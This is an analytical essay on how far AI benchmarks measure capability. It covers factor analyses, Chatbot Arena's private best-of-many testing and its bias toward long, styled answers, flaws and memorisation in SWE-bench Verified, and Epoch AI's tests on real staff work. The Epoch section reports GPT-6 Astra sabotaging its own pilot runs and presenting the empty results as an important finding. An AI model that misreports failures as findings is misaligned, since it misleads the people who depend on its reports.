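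The argument for a second factor relies on the second component's variance, which the paper reports as 1.88 in the last period. The usual rule of thumb accepts a component if its variance is above 1. But 1.88 is impossible, because the four tests have a total variance of 4 and the first component accounts for 2.56, leaving at most 1.44. The appendix suggests that the figures in that column are too large by a factor of n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models. With four models, the correct value would be about 1.41. This is unremarkable, because four models allow only three components, whose variances must average 1.33.

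No second component passed the shuffling test in any of the seven analyses, but this is weak evidence against specialisation because the test could hardly ever have found one. In the analysis of 19 models on five tests, the first component accounts for 4.50 of a total variance of 5. A second component would have to exceed 1.48 to pass, and only 0.50 is left. The same problem occurs in six of the seven analyses.

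The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is based on eight models in the first period and seven in the second. Krakauer regards it as real divergence because the models within each period were released close together and had little time to improve. But the first period lasted 13 months and the second about six, so the earlier models may well have differed more in overall quality. If the spread of general ability shrank to 55% of its former size and nothing else changed, this range restriction would lower a correlation of 0.90 to 0.73.

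Ceiling effects would narrow the spread of scores further. Krakauer considers a benchmark saturated, and useless for factor analysis, once the best models pass 90%, but keeps the same four tests in every period. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a score of 90% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, as large as many of the gaps between strong models. Correlations between benchmarks then fall even if no model has specialised, as happens with IQ tests that are too easy.

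Krakauer also reports trade-offs between abilities, but these mostly result from arithmetic. After removing the first component from the scores of 19 models on five tests, Krakauer found that 7 of the 10 correlations were negative and interpreted this as gains in one ability at the expense of another. But when the tests have nearly equal weights, what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, so a model that is above expectation on one test has to be below it on others. With five tests, the average remaining correlation must be close to −0.25, and Krakauer's was −0.24.

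The correlations stayed positive for two pairs, competition mathematics with graduate-level science (0.59) and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). This may reflect a real division between difficult reasoning and routine execution, though 19 models are too few to establish it.

The paper's most useful result supports a general factor. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of the five benchmarks. After Krakauer subtracted this trend, the first component still explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%, so models' overall improvement over time accounts for only part of the factor. The 156-model analysis is further evidence that the factor persists, since it found one strong factor on tests that include several from 2025. Models may be specialising, but Krakauer's data can't show it.

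### Whether the factor is just model size

Larger models also tend to be better at everything. Kearns examined 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. All had been tested on 19 sets of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from logic to detecting sarcasm. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors jointly explained. Size explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns concludes that the factor is mostly a proxy for size, and that Ilić and Gignac's general factor is too, although size explained only 25% of the differences on that one.

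Kearns proposes a model in which size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores:

capability = weight × log(size) + remainder,

transformed score = loadings × capabilities + error.

The transformation accounts for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions and for scores flattening out near 100%. This statistical model has three main factors instead of one, which explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first covers simple counting and reading of formulas, and the second covers common sense and sarcasm. The third, which appears mainly in the largest AI models, covers puzzles that require keeping track of many steps.

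The thesis's figures don't support dismissing the general factor as an effect of size. When Kearns subtracted the effect of size from every score, the average correlation between puzzle sets fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, and the variance of the largest factor fell by a fifth. Analyzing the transformed scores without size gave almost the same split between factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So transforming the scores broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. Because the model allows its factors to correlate, a general ability could still underlie all three.

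Even a perfect correlation with size wouldn't make general ability an illusion. Size might be what gives a model more of it.

Kearns then tested how well each method could predict scores on each of the 19 sets of puzzles. The method estimated capabilities from the other 18 sets, used the lowest 80% of scores on the remaining set to learn how those capabilities related to it, and then predicted the highest 20%. This is a demanding test of whether a general measure still works for the best performers.

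| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error, lowest 80% | Average squared error, highest 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns's model | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Principal components | 0.91 | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 1.70 | 3.56 |

Kearns's model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). A single set accounts for 70% of the gap in average error among the highest scores. The result for size alone is more informative, because an AI model's scores on other puzzles predicted its score on new ones much better than its size did, especially among the highest scores. The scores must therefore share something besides size.

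### What the rival explanations predict for the best models

Epoch AI describes two extremes, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can raise only that ability. The best model should then also be good at tasks nobody trained it for. It would still lose on some tests, because of ordinary tail divergence and the small gaps between leading models, but its weaknesses should look random and change from one version to the next.

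In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, and later models are better at all of them because customers want them all and companies work on each one. The best models should then have lasting strengths and weaknesses that match their makers' priorities. Removing the time trend, as Krakauer did, can't rule this out, because a company with more money can release a model that beats others from the same month at everything, even if the abilities are unrelated.

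Shared training data could also produce a general factor. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so a model that has learned more of it will do better on every test that the text covers. In that case, the leading models' advantage should shrink on tasks that are rare in the data. The weak correlation with picture puzzles would fit this explanation, but also a separate difficulty with vision.

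The second component in Epoch's data slightly favours the contingent view. Several Claude models in a row were strong at operating software and weaker at advanced mathematics, which matches what Anthropic was known to be working on. Epoch regards this as weak evidence.

Results from the leading models of 2026 don't settle whether AI benchmarks share one general factor. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* compares the two models on nine benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra leads on five and Claude Fable 5.1 on four, a split at least as even as two equally able models with random errors would produce about half the time. Some of the gaps are also too small to trust. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% on a scientific research benchmark in that comparison, but 68.1% on the same benchmark in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. That 3.5-point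 difference is larger than the gap between the two models on three of the nine benchmarks. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI Cartography* that leaderboard scores contain substantial measurement noise.

A result from robotics supports both views. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for its predecessor, and Hindustan Times reports that it improved even on robot tasks it had never explicitly trained for. One would expect such transfer from a single underlying ability. But GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%, which put it 35 points behind Fable 5.2, while it trailed by only 4 points on a difficult coding benchmark. Unless the robot test is extremely sensitive to small differences in general ability, Fable 5.2 must have a more specific advantage.

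Epoch suggests testing this more directly by finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has seen, then checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. Outsiders can't easily do this because they don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell what would be unusual for them. Published benchmarks are also a biased sample, since a test gets more attention when the best models fail it.

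## Chatbot Arena and the effect of submitting only the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by visitors' votes, without fixed questions or correct answers. A visitor types a prompt, two models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or calls a tie. The site names the models only after the vote. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023. It became a company, LMArena, in 2025, which renamed itself Arena in 2026.

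*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) already described its leaderboard as one of the most referenced in the field. In May 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro as first on every LMArena leaderboard, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 평가의 역설*. Each vote behind the ranking records only which of two answers one visitor preferred, but such announcements present the ranking as a list of the most capable models.

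### From votes to ratings

The leaderboard's ratings work like chess ratings, so a model that is 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the votes. At first the site updated ratings after each vote, as chess federations do after each game. It then switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

The software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes at once. A model with strength π gets a rating of 400 × log₁₀ π plus a constant.

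If a model's opponents have well-established ratings close to its own, its rating after n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000.

### Choosing the luckiest version

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some companies tested many versions of an unreleased model under code names and published only the score they liked best. They counted 27 versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. These counts are approximate because the team identified each version's maker by asking the version itself. Many of the team worked at Cohere, whose own models are on the leaderboard.

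Publishing only the best score inflates it even if all the versions are equally good, because the version with the highest score has probably also had the most luck. This is regressional Goodhart. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the average size of the largest of N normally distributed errors, which converts into rating points as follows:

| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess of the best score | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
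|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 21 | 12 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operators, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The operators replied that the margins of error, about 21 points either way, overlap. They are right that the gap is ordinary noise, since two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a company that can discard the lower score still benefits from that noise.

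In practice, versions of a model differ in quality. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of τ and the measurements have a standard error of σ. The best of N scores is then expected to exceed the versions' average by E × √(τ² + σ²), where E is the number of standard errors in the table. The part due to luck is

E × σ² / √(τ² + σ²).

If a company tests 27 equally good versions and each score has a standard error of 11 points, the best score is 22 points too high. If the versions' true ratings also have a standard deviation of 11 points, the best score leads the average by about 31 points, and half of that lead is luck. If the standard deviation is 22 points, the lead is 49 points, of which only 10 are luck. So when the versions differ more, the company gains more from testing them, and a smaller share of the lead is luck.

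This explains much of the dispute over the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues first reported a gain of about 100 points. In the paper's later simulation, 20 versions gain about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper still gives 100 points for ten. Arena replied that the original figure depended entirely on a spread the researchers had chosen, and estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 points in the table for equally good versions.

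Picking the best of 20 versions gains 50 points only if their scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If the standard error of each score is 11 points, only about 8 of the 50 points are luck, and the rest is a real difference in how much voters like the versions. Arena considers it good that its site helps companies find their best models. This is a fair defence if voters prefer the versions that are better in general, but a version can also win votes through its style.

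### What a fresh test removes

If the winning version is rated again using only new votes, its expected score is its true rating, because the errors in those votes had no effect on which version was chosen. If the site instead adds the new votes to the old ones, the excess shrinks gradually. A version rated 22 points too high after 1,000 votes is still about 7 points too high after 2,000 more, and 1 point too high after another 18,000.

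Arena is therefore right that the bias shrinks towards zero as votes accumulate, but companies announce their rankings on the day of release, when the bias is largest.

Arena also denied favouring certain companies. It said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. In the same reply, it promised that a future policy would state explicitly that developers may test multiple versions, which the old policy had evidently not made clear. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory that had tested a model privately.

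### Unequal access to votes and prompts

A developer whose models appear in more battles also sees more of the prompts that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received a combined 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3% on any day. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

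Arena also objected that open models' share was 40.9%, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The figures differ mostly because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding models with downloadable weights brings Singh and colleagues' total to 38.6%.

The prompts are useful because some of them recur. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of Arena data and tested them against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site where a language model judges the answers.

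| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but general knowledge didn't improve. Arena objected that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the result isn't evidence about ratings on the site. Singh and colleagues point out that rankings on the two correlate at 98.6%, but that correlation comes from existing models and may not hold for a model trained on the site's prompts. The experiment is good evidence that training on such data helps a model do well on the site's kind of prompt, but it can't show how many rating points the model would gain.

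The paper also criticises how the site retires models. By the researchers' count, the site had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but listed only 47 as retired. A model that left early keeps a rating based on a different mix of prompts from the one later models face. The share of prompts in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four invented models, retiring one of them halfway through changed the ranking of all four. The simulation shows that retiring models can distort a ranking, but it doesn't measure how much this distorted Chatbot Arena's.

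### Llama 4 in April 2025

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" (Willison, 2025). The version people could download was a different model. After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters.

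The downloadable version then entered the leaderboard in 32nd place, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta answered that it experiments with many versions. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models. It adds that Meta had labelled its submission experimental but hadn't said that the score didn't apply to the public model.

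Luck probably wasn't the main problem, though people often cite the episode together with the 27 private versions. Nobody outside the companies knows what the other versions scored, and new votes for the experimental model would not have corrected the misleading claim, because the public model was a different one. The public model was also stronger than its Arena rank suggests. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page lists it as 15th of the 101 models in the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time of its release.

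The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model's answers were longer and more heavily formatted than usual, with frequent emoticons. Meta had tuned the model to produce answers voters like, which is an example of adversarial Goodhart.

### Votes for style

More votes reduce random error, but they don't correct for voters who consistently prefer something other than a better answer. If voters like long answers, the ranking will favor models that write them, however many votes are collected.

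The Berkeley group behind the site tried to remove this effect in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It added style to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference.

For length, the style difference is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), which the group then rescaled. Dividing by the total makes 20 extra words matter much more in a short answer than in a long one. The software estimates γ and the models' strengths together from the votes, and the corrected ranking uses only the strengths.

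Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient (γ) of 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for lists, headers and bold type. If one unit on the rescaled measure is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer that much longer than its rival would win 56% of votes between equally strong models. That advantage equals about 43 rating points, which is more than a developer would gain by chance from picking the best-scoring of 50 equally strong versions.

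| Model | Original rank | Rank after correcting for length | Rank after correcting for length and formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 10 |

The two small models fell and the two Claude models rose, which fits what many users had suspected. GPT-4o mini's high rank had surprised people who expected the Arena to rank models by capability. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributes the rank partly to the model's use of lists and line breaks, and partly to Claude refusing too many requests. Correcting for style doesn't remove the effect of refusals, and arguably shouldn't, since a refusal may be a real fault.

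In 2025 the operators extended the correction to emojis and tone, using a language model to label each answer from very negative to very positive. Arena reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 fell in the corrected ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. This is only indirect evidence about flattery, because an answer's tone doesn't determine whether it tells users what they want to hear.

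These corrections can also remove real differences in quality. An answer may be long because it explains each step, and visitors may prefer it for the explanation. LMSYS acknowledged that its data couldn't separate the effect of length from that of a better explanation, and hoped to run randomised trials. The corrected ranking is probably closer to a ranking of ability, but nobody knows how much new error the corrections introduced.

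### The leaderboard in 2026

As of 2026, Arena still lets companies test several versions privately. Under the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site collects at least 1,000 votes on an unreleased model and shares the result only with the developer. If the developer then releases the model, Arena labels its score preliminary until enough new votes come in. Arena added this label in September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The rules don't commit Arena to discarding the earlier votes, so the score may still partly reflect luck for a while.

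Singh and colleagues asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time. Arena has adopted neither, but it now publishes a list of retired models, and it normally shows all public models equally often. To prevent another case like Llama 4, a company that wants a score before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

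The operators have corrected other biases too. Since September 2025 they have removed votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. In May 2026 they began to include votes from battles that start in the middle of an ordinary chat, and adjusted for two biases in those votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier replies.

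Arena also earns money from companies it ranks. It sells evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses, and investors valued it at $1.7 billion in January 2026 (LMArena, 2026).

In mid-October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led the text leaderboard with 1525 points, give or take 9, and Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 1507, according to ITHome's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The lead is probably real but small, since a model 18 points ahead of another is expected to win about 53% of the votes between them. The tenth model had 1494 points. Submitting 27 equally good versions and keeping the best score would be expected to add 22 points, enough to move it to second place. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra joined the leaderboard in November, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*.

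The October ranking also differed from the results of harder tests. GPT-6 Astra wasn't among the top ten, though it had beaten Gemini 4 Argon on the ARC-AGI-3 games under both setups. Claude Opus 4.6, which had joined in February, was level with the much newer Claude Fable 5.1. The most likely reason is that many visitors ask questions all the leading models answer well, so the votes probably depend more on tone and layout.

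## Coding benchmarks and the work they stand for

Coding benchmarks avoid the main weakness of Chatbot Arena's votes, because a pleasant tone can't help a program pass its tests. The best-known one, SWE-bench Verified, also resembles paid work much more than most tests do. Epoch AI contrasts it with earlier coding benchmarks, which set short puzzles to solve from scratch, while working programmers mostly change large existing codebases. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33% when the benchmark came out in August 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% by September 2026. Yet people who checked AI work by hand kept finding that much of it wasn't good enough to use.

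### From a bug report to the hidden tests

Each task starts from a problem that developers have already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the original report of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to fix the problem by editing the code. It can't see the tests that will grade its edit. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The others already pass, and check that the edit hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

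One task comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. Python lets programmers add type hints, which are notes on what kind of value a variable should hold. A user complained that the diagrams ignored these hints, and gave an example in which a variable `a` should have appeared as a string (a piece of text). The developers fixed this partly by writing a new function called `get_annotation`, and their tests load that function by name, although the name doesn't appear in the user's report. A model that fixes the diagrams correctly but calls its function something else will fail, because the test file stops with an error before it checks any diagrams.

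OpenAI had tried to remove tasks like this one. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, which other researchers had released in 2023. In one task, the hidden test required a warning message with the exact wording that the project's developers had settled on in a discussion the model couldn't read. Three reviewers looked at each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious problem. This removed 68% of the tasks, and OpenAI picked the final 500 from the rest. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% to 33%, mostly because fewer of the tasks were impossible.

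The score also depends on the software around the model, which lets it search files and run commands. On a smaller version of the benchmark, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with one setup and 28.3% with another. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly when Epoch upgraded its setup in February 2026. Better software therefore explains part of the rise in scores since 2024.

### What OpenAI's audit found

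Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures. Its report, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covers 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised.

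They found serious flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, like the function name in the Pylint task. In 26, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. One of these came from SymPy, a mathematics library whose developers had fixed three problems at once. The description covers only one of the problems, but the tests cover all three. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

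OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model often failed, where flaws are likely to be concentrated, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500, and some of the 362 unaudited tasks may be flawed too. Even this minimum is higher than the error rate of 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier.

If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, which OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and 80.9% would have been close to the limit. Scores have since exceeded that limit. On September 1, 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. The flawed tasks therefore contributed between 13 and 16 points to its score.

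A model can pass a test that requires an unstated detail by either guessing the detail or remembering it. Some of these details are guessable, since a programmer who reads enough of Pylint's code might well choose the function name the test requires. The score alone is not enough to determine how often a model guessed and how often it remembered.

### What the models remembered

All 12 projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI warned in 2024 that large models had probably seen some of the tasks in training, and it became more worried when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them involved Django, a toolkit for building websites, and required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify. In its private reasoning, the model correctly recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A human expert on Django might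 have known this too, but the task is meant to test whether a model can work out a fix, and this model already knew what the developers had done.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 could see the correct fix and had 15 turns to draw details out of each model. A second model looked for cases where GPT-5 had given away too much. OpenAI concluded that all three had seen at least some of the tasks or solutions in training, and published one example for each. They aren't equally convincing:

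- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number. It replied with the text of the bug report and the correct fix, down to the line numbers. There was nothing in the question to guess from, so this is very strong evidence of memorisation.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, that the developers later deleted. But those lines were in the public code before the fix, and a model taking the test can read them anyway. The example shows that Claude had learned Astropy's code, which is less damaging than having learned the answer.
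- GPT-5.2 received most of a one-sentence description, which said that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. It proposed to stop early if the username or password was missing. OpenAI describes this as the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 put the right lines in the wrong place. Its version could reject valid logins on websites that identify people by email address. A good programmer might have written the same two lines from the hint alone.

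The audit shows that contamination exists, but not how much it raised the scores, because it doesn't give the number of tasks each model could recite. OpenAI's conclusion that further gains no longer reflect meaningful improvement in software development is stronger than this evidence supports. OpenAI was still sensible to stop reporting the scores, because the benchmark no longer separates the best models well. The top three in September were within four tasks of one another, and Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark because it is saturated.

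### Whether maintainers would merge the code

Even a perfect set of hidden tests would check only whether the code works. Open-source maintainers, who read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the official version, also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, first compared the two standards in 2025, using 18 large tasks and one model, with its own staff as reviewers. The human solutions to these tasks changed more than 500 lines on average. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a bigger study, in which four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. All but 31 had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without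 knowing which changes were human.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had merged all of them years before. METR uses 68% as the human baseline and divides the models' merge rates by it. After this adjustment, the models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

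Without the adjustment the gap is 35 points rather than 24. The 11-point difference reflects maintainers being strict or inconsistent with human work too. Going by METR's averages, the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, so the maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI changes that passed, compared with 68% of the human ones. The human figure comes from only 47 changes, and METR's margins of error don't allow for this. If the true human rate were 55%, the adjusted gap would be 16 points, and if it were 81%, the gap would be 30. Sampling error in the human figure could therefore change the gap considerably but is unlikely to remove it.

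Contamination is a poor explanation for the remaining 24 points, because the maintainers reviewed the same changes that were tested. A model that had memorised the developers' fix would presumably have passed both the tests and the review. Most of the gap must come from things the tests didn't cover. Maintainers rejected many changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, but they also found some that broke other code or didn't really solve the problem, so the tests were sometimes too weak as well as too strict.

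METR also estimated the length of tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long they take a human.

| Model | Changes that passed the tests, out of 95 tasks | Task length at 50% success, by the tests | Task length at 50% success, by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
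| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 passed about as many tests as Claude Opus 4 but did worse with the maintainers, who often objected to the quality of its code. These lengths are rough because the benchmark contains few very short or very long tasks. METR found only weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, and that evidence disappeared when METR looked only at models that were the best of their time.

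Maintainers in METR's study reviewed failed changes for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected acceptable work. This result is compatible with OpenAI's audit, though the two seem to conflict. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 19%. Also, OpenAI checked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether it had rejected one. An unfair test doesn't change the result for a model whose code was bad anyway, and bad code was probably more common with METR's older models.

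The maintainers' verdicts don't show that AI models are unable to write mergeable code, because each model had only one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the style problems. But the maintainers also didn't penalize missing tests, which they would normally ask a contributor to add.

METR reported in July 2025 that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used early-2025 AI tools. This surprised many people, since the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The slowdown is a little less surprising if about half of the solutions that passed would have needed more work.

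### Newer coding benchmarks

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified because it found less contamination in Pro, and no model could recite a complete fix. But according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, a later OpenAI audit found faults that broke about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. As in SWE-bench Verified, these included tests that required details the tasks didn't state.

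Private code is a more reliable way to avoid contamination. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks, such as correcting bills or calculating taxes, from code that companies don't publish. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%. The tasks are also harder and often involve several connected programs, so contamination doesn't explain the whole drop from 97%. Ten tasks is also a small sample. If a model's success rate varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 35 points, its average has a standard error of about 11 points, however many times the model tries each task.

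Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, changed what counts as success in its *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), which grades code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave Fable 5.2 a score of 49.1%, the highest of the models it compared. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored within half a point of its flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, at about a fifth of the cost.

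Mergeability is a better proxy for useful code than hidden tests alone, and a score near 50% leaves plenty of room to tell models apart. METR's maintainers rejected a third of the human fixes, so a skilled human might not score close to 100%, and a model that scores 49% isn't necessarily half as good as a professional. Developers can also train models to suit maintainers' taste, as Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 to suit Chatbot Arena's voters. That would do less harm here, provided maintainers prefer code that is easier to work with.

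### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on the work of its own staff. The October round had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each received about the same background information as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help.

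*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores AI models by the share of items they meet on the checklist for human employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each, though the paper explains that a task with a 65% score is still a failed task. The models did best at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

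A month later Epoch tested the next versions. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again no model, including the two that top the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

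Whether a 17-point gap between two models with the same index score is surprising depends first on the number of tasks. October's comparison used 11. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with an SD of 20 points, the gap would have a standard error of 6 points. With an SD of 30, the standard error would be 9 points. So the gap is probably real, but the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 17 points.

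Ordinary tail divergence would also produce a gap, even if no one had gamed a benchmark. Suppose the index correlates at 0.9 with performance on this kind of work, and models' true scores on the work have an SD of 20 points. Two models with equal index scores would then typically differ by about 12 points on the work, and one pair in six would differ by 17 or more. Contamination could add to the gap if it had inflated one company's benchmark scores more than the other's, but Epoch's results don't show that it did.

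Other tests of professional work don't agree on which model is better. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, which awards partial credit on 122 long assignments, although Fable's score left out nine of them. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) also ranked Astra first overall, on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but called it bad at software engineering. Most likely, each model is better at some kinds of work, and each test samples a different mix. Epoch's tasks are a fair sample of what one small research organisation needs, and a law firm could reasonably prefer the other model.

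The finding that no model met the standard on any task may partly reflect how the tasks were chosen. Epoch had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If an employer drops each task once AI can do it, the models will always fail the remaining tasks.

A complete failure can also be closer to success than it looks. If a task has a checklist of 20 items and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 20 only 2% of the time. With a 97% chance per item, it would do so 54% of the time, and with a 99% chance, 82% of the time. Real items aren't independent, and Hong and colleagues warn that the models may be passing the easy ones, so the last few could take much longer. But an employer who looked only at finished tasks might see almost no progress for years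 and then a lot at once.

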